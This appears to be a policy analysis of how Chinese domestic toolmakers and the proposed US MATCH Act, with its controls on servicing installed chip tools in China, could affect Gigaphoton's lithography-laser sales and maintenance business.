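That replacement has begun to affect sales. Five large Japanese suppliers together sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026, and Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, attributes the fall to China's own toolmakers. The fall is a poor guide to Gigaphoton's results, however, because Chinese firms have made most of their progress in etching, deposition, cleaning and similar steps, and lithography remains the gap in their range. A supply-chain executive told Nikkei Asia that most Chinese production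 lines still use scanners from ASML or Nikon, even if the machines are old.

Scanner sales are a closer guide, since every new scanner needs a laser. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, 33% of its sales in 2025 and about 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Nikon sold 11 ArF immersion scanners worldwide in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. China's share of ASML's sales fell partly because sales to other countries grew, and many ASML scanners have Cymer lasers. Even so, Gigaphoton has probably been supplying fewer new lasers for China than at the peak of the stockpiling.

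Servicing should hold up better than laser sales. The scanners that China bought in 2023 and 2024 will need new laser chambers for as long as they run, and Gigaphoton earns money on every pulse from those that use its lasers. If the controls and the stockpiling have changed its business in China, they have most likely shifted it from selling lasers to maintaining them. That would leave Gigaphoton more exposed to proposals in Washington to restrict servicing.

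### Chinese light-source makers

China's best-known maker of lithography lasers is Beijing RSLaser. Tom's Hardware reports that it shipped the country's first high-power excimer laser in 2018 under a state research programme, and that it has a prototype ArF laser for scanners of the 90 and 65 nm generations. The prototype fires 4,000 pulses a second. Gigaphoton released an ArF laser that fires 6,000 pulses a second in 2006. Pulse rate is only one measure of a laser, but it helps determine how much light a scanner gets and so how fast it can work.

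Tom's Hardware reports that Cymer, Gigaphoton and the US company Coherent hold more than 80% of the market for ArF excimer lasers. This seems to conflict with 高久's statement that only two companies in the world make excimer lasers for lithography, unless the figure also counts lasers for other uses. By either account, RSLaser is not yet an alternative for a plant that runs immersion scanners.

The Chinese government is paying to change this. The third phase of its national chip fund, launched in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($48 billion), focuses on lithography, and several cities have policies to support local makers of lasers and light sources. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign tools to study how their subsystems and components fit together. If Gigaphoton's 2018 estimate was roughly right, Chinese plants have many of its lasers, so engineers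 there have had plenty of chances to examine one. Even if they copied the design, they would still have to match the life of its chambers and optics, which Gigaphoton has spent two decades extending.

### Whether Gigaphoton has supplied SMEE

No public document appears to show Gigaphoton selling a laser to SMEE, the Shanghai scanner maker. Gigaphoton's 2017 and 2025 presentations list only ASML, Nikon and Canon as buyers of its lithography lasers. This is weak evidence that it never supplied SMEE, because a customer that bought a few units for prototypes might not be listed.

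The dates suggest that SMEE has used a foreign laser. It built a prototype ArF scanner, the SSA600, in 2011, seven years before RSLaser shipped its first high-power laser. If Gigaphoton and Cymer were the only makers of lithography lasers at the time, one of them probably supplied the light source, directly or through an intermediary. There is no public evidence favouring either company.

SMEE has needed few lasers. TrendForce reports that SMEE has said its 90 nm ArF scanner, the SSA600, is in mass production, but Tom's Hardware reports that it never reached sustained commercial sales. A government contract that some sources had linked to 28 nm chips turned out to be for a KrF machine. One Chinese chipmaker told a supplier that its SMEE scanner still did not work properly after a year in the plant.

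Newer projects could need more lasers. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with SMEE among its shareholders, is building immersion scanners, and Tom's Hardware puts its 2026 output at five machines. The first are due to go to chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The maker of their light sources is not public. RSLaser's known prototype falls well short of what an immersion scanner requires, so the machines must contain either an unannounced, better Chinese laser or a foreign one.

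## The dispute over servicing tools already installed in China

An export ban stops the sale of new machines, but those already in China can keep running as long as someone maintains them. Since October 2022, US companies have needed a licence to service tools in China's advanced chip plants. Japan and the Netherlands did not adopt that restriction in 2023, and their companies kept servicing machines that they could no longer freely sell there. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend US law to allied companies if their governments did not restrict servicing too. Under one version, US agencies would have to consider controls on "deep ultraviolet light sources", Gigaphoton's main product.

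### US requests from 2024 and the exemption for Japan

In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said publicly that the United States was pressing allies to stop their companies from servicing certain tools for Chinese customers. He took the request to the Netherlands and Japan in June. By July the Biden administration was warning that it might act alone under the foreign direct product rule, through which the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods produced with US technology. The first Trump administration had used the rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign-made chips.

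BIS applied the rule to chip tools on 2 December 2024. It claimed authority over certain foreign-made tools going to China, and over a wider range going to some blacklisted Chinese companies. A single chip made with US technology could bring a tool under the rule. But BIS exempted exports from a list of countries including Japan and the Netherlands, so the rule did not affect lasers Gigaphoton shipped from Japan.

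In 2025, members of Congress called for controls on components and servicing as well. That October, the House select committee on China reported that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion in 2024 on tools from five large suppliers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, later co-sponsored the MATCH Act.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Its full title is U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Later that month Baumgartner offered a revised text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for the Foreign Affairs Committee. Both versions follow the same steps:

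1. US agencies review which equipment needs controls and which Chinese sites to restrict.
2. From the day the bill becomes law, they ask allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls.
3. By a deadline, they either certify to Congress that every such country has done so or list those that have not.
4. If they cannot certify this, they impose US controls on exports from the listed countries and on servicing at the restricted sites.

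The two versions differ mainly in their deadlines and in how they treat servicing. The last column below shows the early December compromise, as reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

| | Bill of 2 April | Substitute | Reported compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review due | 60 days | 90 days | Not reported |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
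| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Servicing at restricted sites | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no stated policy of denial | Licence instead of an outright ban |

It is not entirely clear whether the substitute applies a presumption of denial to servicing licences. It sets that presumption for exports to restricted sites but omits the words from the servicing requirement. A later clause has the agencies certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the presumption of denial in the preceding clause, or only that US and allied authorities must use the same test.

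Both versions of the bill would extend US authority to almost any modern machine. US rules normally disregard controlled US content if it makes up no more than 25% of the value of a foreign product going to China. The bill would lower that threshold to zero and also cover foreign products containing chips that were presumably designed or made with US technology, even indirectly. A lithography laser has electronic controls, so Gigaphoton probably could not escape US authority by replacing the laser's American parts.

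### Whether the bill covers a light source

The substitute would restrict some equipment throughout China and nearly all equipment at certain sites. The countrywide control would cover "key chokepoint" equipment and components, which are those that China does not make in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Exporting these anywhere in China would face a presumption of denial, with an exemption for some foreign-owned plants.

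Light sources are among the components that the agencies must assess for this list, but the substitute does not add them automatically. If the agencies leave them off, they must explain why and certify that the US government has no information suggesting that light sources qualify. An agency would find it much easier to list light sources than to certify this. (The clause cites the wrong paragraph for the components, but its purpose is fairly clear.)

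Lasers for immersion scanners would very probably meet the test, since the known prototype from Beijing RSLaser falls well short of what those scanners need. KrF lasers are harder to predict because the result depends on how good Chinese models are and how many China makes. The phrase "deep ultraviolet light sources" includes KrF lasers. If the agencies listed all such sources, the US controls would cover KrF and dry ArF lasers, which mostly fall outside Japan's rules on parts. Those two types made up about three-quarters of the Gigaphoton lasers in use in early 2017.

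A laser for an immersion scanner might also qualify without the review. The substitute automatically lists parts built into equipment if a licence with a presumption of denial is already required, but it does not make clear whether that requirement must apply to the equipment or to the part. If it must apply to the equipment, a laser inside a restricted scanner would qualify.

The second control depends on the customer. It covers Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and any plants of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC that were under US end-user controls on 1 January 2026. It also covers every site of a Chinese toolmaker, so the scanner makers SMEE and Shanghai Aishengna would be restricted.

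The table shows how the substitute would apply to a Gigaphoton laser if the United States has imposed its own controls and Japan has not adopted matching ones.

| Customer in China | New laser shipped from Japan | Service visit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Chinese chip plant | Prohibited | US licence |
| SMEE or another Chinese toolmaker | Prohibited | US licence |
| Other Chinese chip plant | Presumption of denial if the laser is listed | US licence if the laser is listed |
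| Existing foreign-owned plant | Exempt | Probably exempt |

The exemption for foreign-owned plants could matter to Gigaphoton, since several foreign chipmakers that buy its servicing have plants in China. It covers only plants that exist when the bill becomes law and remain foreign-owned. The exemption from the countrywide controls also mentions only "exports", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers servicing a listed laser. The drafters probably meant to exempt both exports and servicing, since it would make little sense to require a licence to repair a laser that Gigaphoton could replace without one.

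### A service visit

The substitute defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote. An engineer in Japan who diagnosed a fault in a restricted plant's laser over a video link would need a licence. A Gigaphoton instructor who taught the plant's staff to maintain the laser would also need one, even at the company's training centre in Changzhou, if the training counted as servicing the plant's lasers.

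Replacement parts may be the bigger problem. The definition covers repair but does not mention the parts used in it, and a separate clause prohibits exports of "all applicable items" to restricted plants. Those items would include a new discharge chamber, so on a literal reading Gigaphoton could get a licence to send an engineer but still be barred from sending the chamber. The agencies might avoid this by treating the part as included in the servicing licence, but the substitute does not require this. Much of Gigaphoton's servicing consists of replacing worn modules, so allowing visits but not parts would have nearly the same effect as a ban on servicing.

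The legal basis for controlling servicing by a Japanese engineer is also weaker than the basis for controlling a shipment. The substitute cites General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule that bars anyone from servicing an item if they know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. A laser that Gigaphoton shipped lawfully years ago involves no such violation. The Commerce Department would have to interpret the rule very broadly or write a new one, and the bill permits "other methods". The substitute also requires official letters to the chief executives of allied companies that make listed equipment and components, setting out the controls and penalties, so the department's view of Gigaphoton's duties should be clear to the company.

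### What Japan would have to change

Japan could avoid US controls on its exports by adopting controls of its own with "the same practical effect". Under that wording, METI could keep a list that names no country if it presumed denial for exports of the listed goods to China. METI would still have to give up some of the discretion it kept in 2023.

Japan would also need new kinds of control. Its catch-all rules require a link to weapons, so METI cannot use them to block the export of an ordinary part to SMIC simply because SMIC makes advanced chips. Its technology controls on chip tools cover design and manufacture but appear to leave out routine servicing. Changing both within 150 days would be difficult. METI took 114 days to bring its 2023 equipment rules from draft into force, but it had negotiated with the United States beforehand, and those rules only extended an existing list.

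Even if Japan complied fully, Gigaphoton's engineers might not be free of US licensing straight away. The substitute requires every allied supplier country to comply before the agencies can certify success. If Japan agreed and the Netherlands refused, the new US export controls would apply to Dutch goods but not Japanese ones. The servicing clause, however, is not limited to countries that refuse. The agencies could lift controls for a country that complied, after notifying Congress.

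### Where the bill stands

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Attaching them to the defence bill could help them pass, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

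Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last main obstacle. He first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defence package. The leaders expected to release the package within days. Both chambers must still pass it, and the president must sign it.

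The compromise combines the April bill's shorter deadline with the substitute's more lenient approach to servicing. If the president signed it on 20 December, allies would have until 19 May 2027. It is unclear from the reports whether the final text still mentions light sources, or whether a servicing licence would cover parts. Those two details matter more to Gigaphoton than whether the deadline is 150 or 240 days. If the text does not mention light sources, the general test for components could still cover them, but the agencies would find it easier to leave them off.

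### The case for limiting servicing

Limits on servicing are the only export control that can reduce the output of scanners China already has. They could work partly because the scanners' lasers need regular new parts and no Chinese supplier has a proven replacement laser for immersion scanners.

Supporters also object to the unequal treatment of US and allied companies. The April bill describes adversaries as exploiting gaps in the current controls, and both versions call for a level playing field. The complaint has some basis in the laser market, where US law applies directly to Cymer, a US company, but not to its rival Gigaphoton.

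Plants could delay the effect of a servicing limit by stockpiling parts. The bill lets the agencies extend the deadline only if they report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Even one spare set of chambers for each laser could delay the effect by several months, though Gigaphoton might not be able to fill so many orders before the deadline. A servicing limit would therefore probably reduce output gradually, starting with plants that had few spares.

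### The objections

The Dutch government objects first to the bill's reach. It called US authority over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten described the bill as "extremely unwise" before a summit on 2 December, and that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen had said in Beijing a week earlier that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in highlighting disagreement among US allies, but the remarks are consistent with what the Dutch government told Politico.

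Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's existing controls had no leakage. Even controls without leakage would not satisfy the bill's supporters, who object mainly to servicing that allied governments allow.

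The cost estimates are for ASML, not Gigaphoton. ASML has told investors to expect about 20% of this year's revenue from China, according to Faisal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, while analysts cited in Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) think the company's 2028 revenue could fall about 10% short of plan. Both figures predate the reports that Congress had softened the servicing rules. The German lens maker Zeiss, an ASML supplier, warned of disruption to chip supply chains. Engineers Online's *Amerikaanse chipwet kan doorwerken in ASML-toeleverketen* (2026) says parts and servicing are the main concern for ASML's Dutch suppliers, but that the effect on orders is not yet known.

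Critics also argue that the bill would help China's own toolmakers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, criticised the bill in October, and *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports the argument that further restrictions may not stop China. The Dutch parliament wrote to US lawmakers that they risked undermining the technological lead they wanted to protect, according to *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026). The argument is plausible, although ASML has a large financial interest in it. A Chinese plant that can still get a Gigaphoton chamber has little reason to risk production on an untested local laser, but a cutoff would give it a reason to try one.

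The size of this effect is less certain. The Chinese government already funds domestic lithography, so a servicing limit would speed up an existing programme. Chinese laser makers would gain customers quickly but would need years of testing to match the life of Gigaphoton's parts. The limit would probably reduce Chinese chip output over the next few years but lead to a stronger Chinese competitor later. Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on how much one values slowing China's production of advanced chips, including AI chips, in the near term.

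Japan's position is harder to establish than the Dutch one. Faisal names Tokyo Electron alongside ASML as a company the bill would restrict, but the objections in these reports come from European officials and companies. The Japanese government has similar grounds to object, since it insisted in 2023 on making its own licensing decisions. It also has a reason to negotiate quietly, because an agreement would leave those decisions with METI.

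Retaliation is a particular concern for Japan. Chow reported that Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill in July, calling it a threat to global supply chains. China's 2026 measures against Japanese companies arose from a dispute over Taiwan, not chip controls, but they indicate that Beijing is willing to pressure individual Japanese firms. Komatsu would be an easier target than Gigaphoton, because China has its own makers of construction machinery but still needs foreign lasers.
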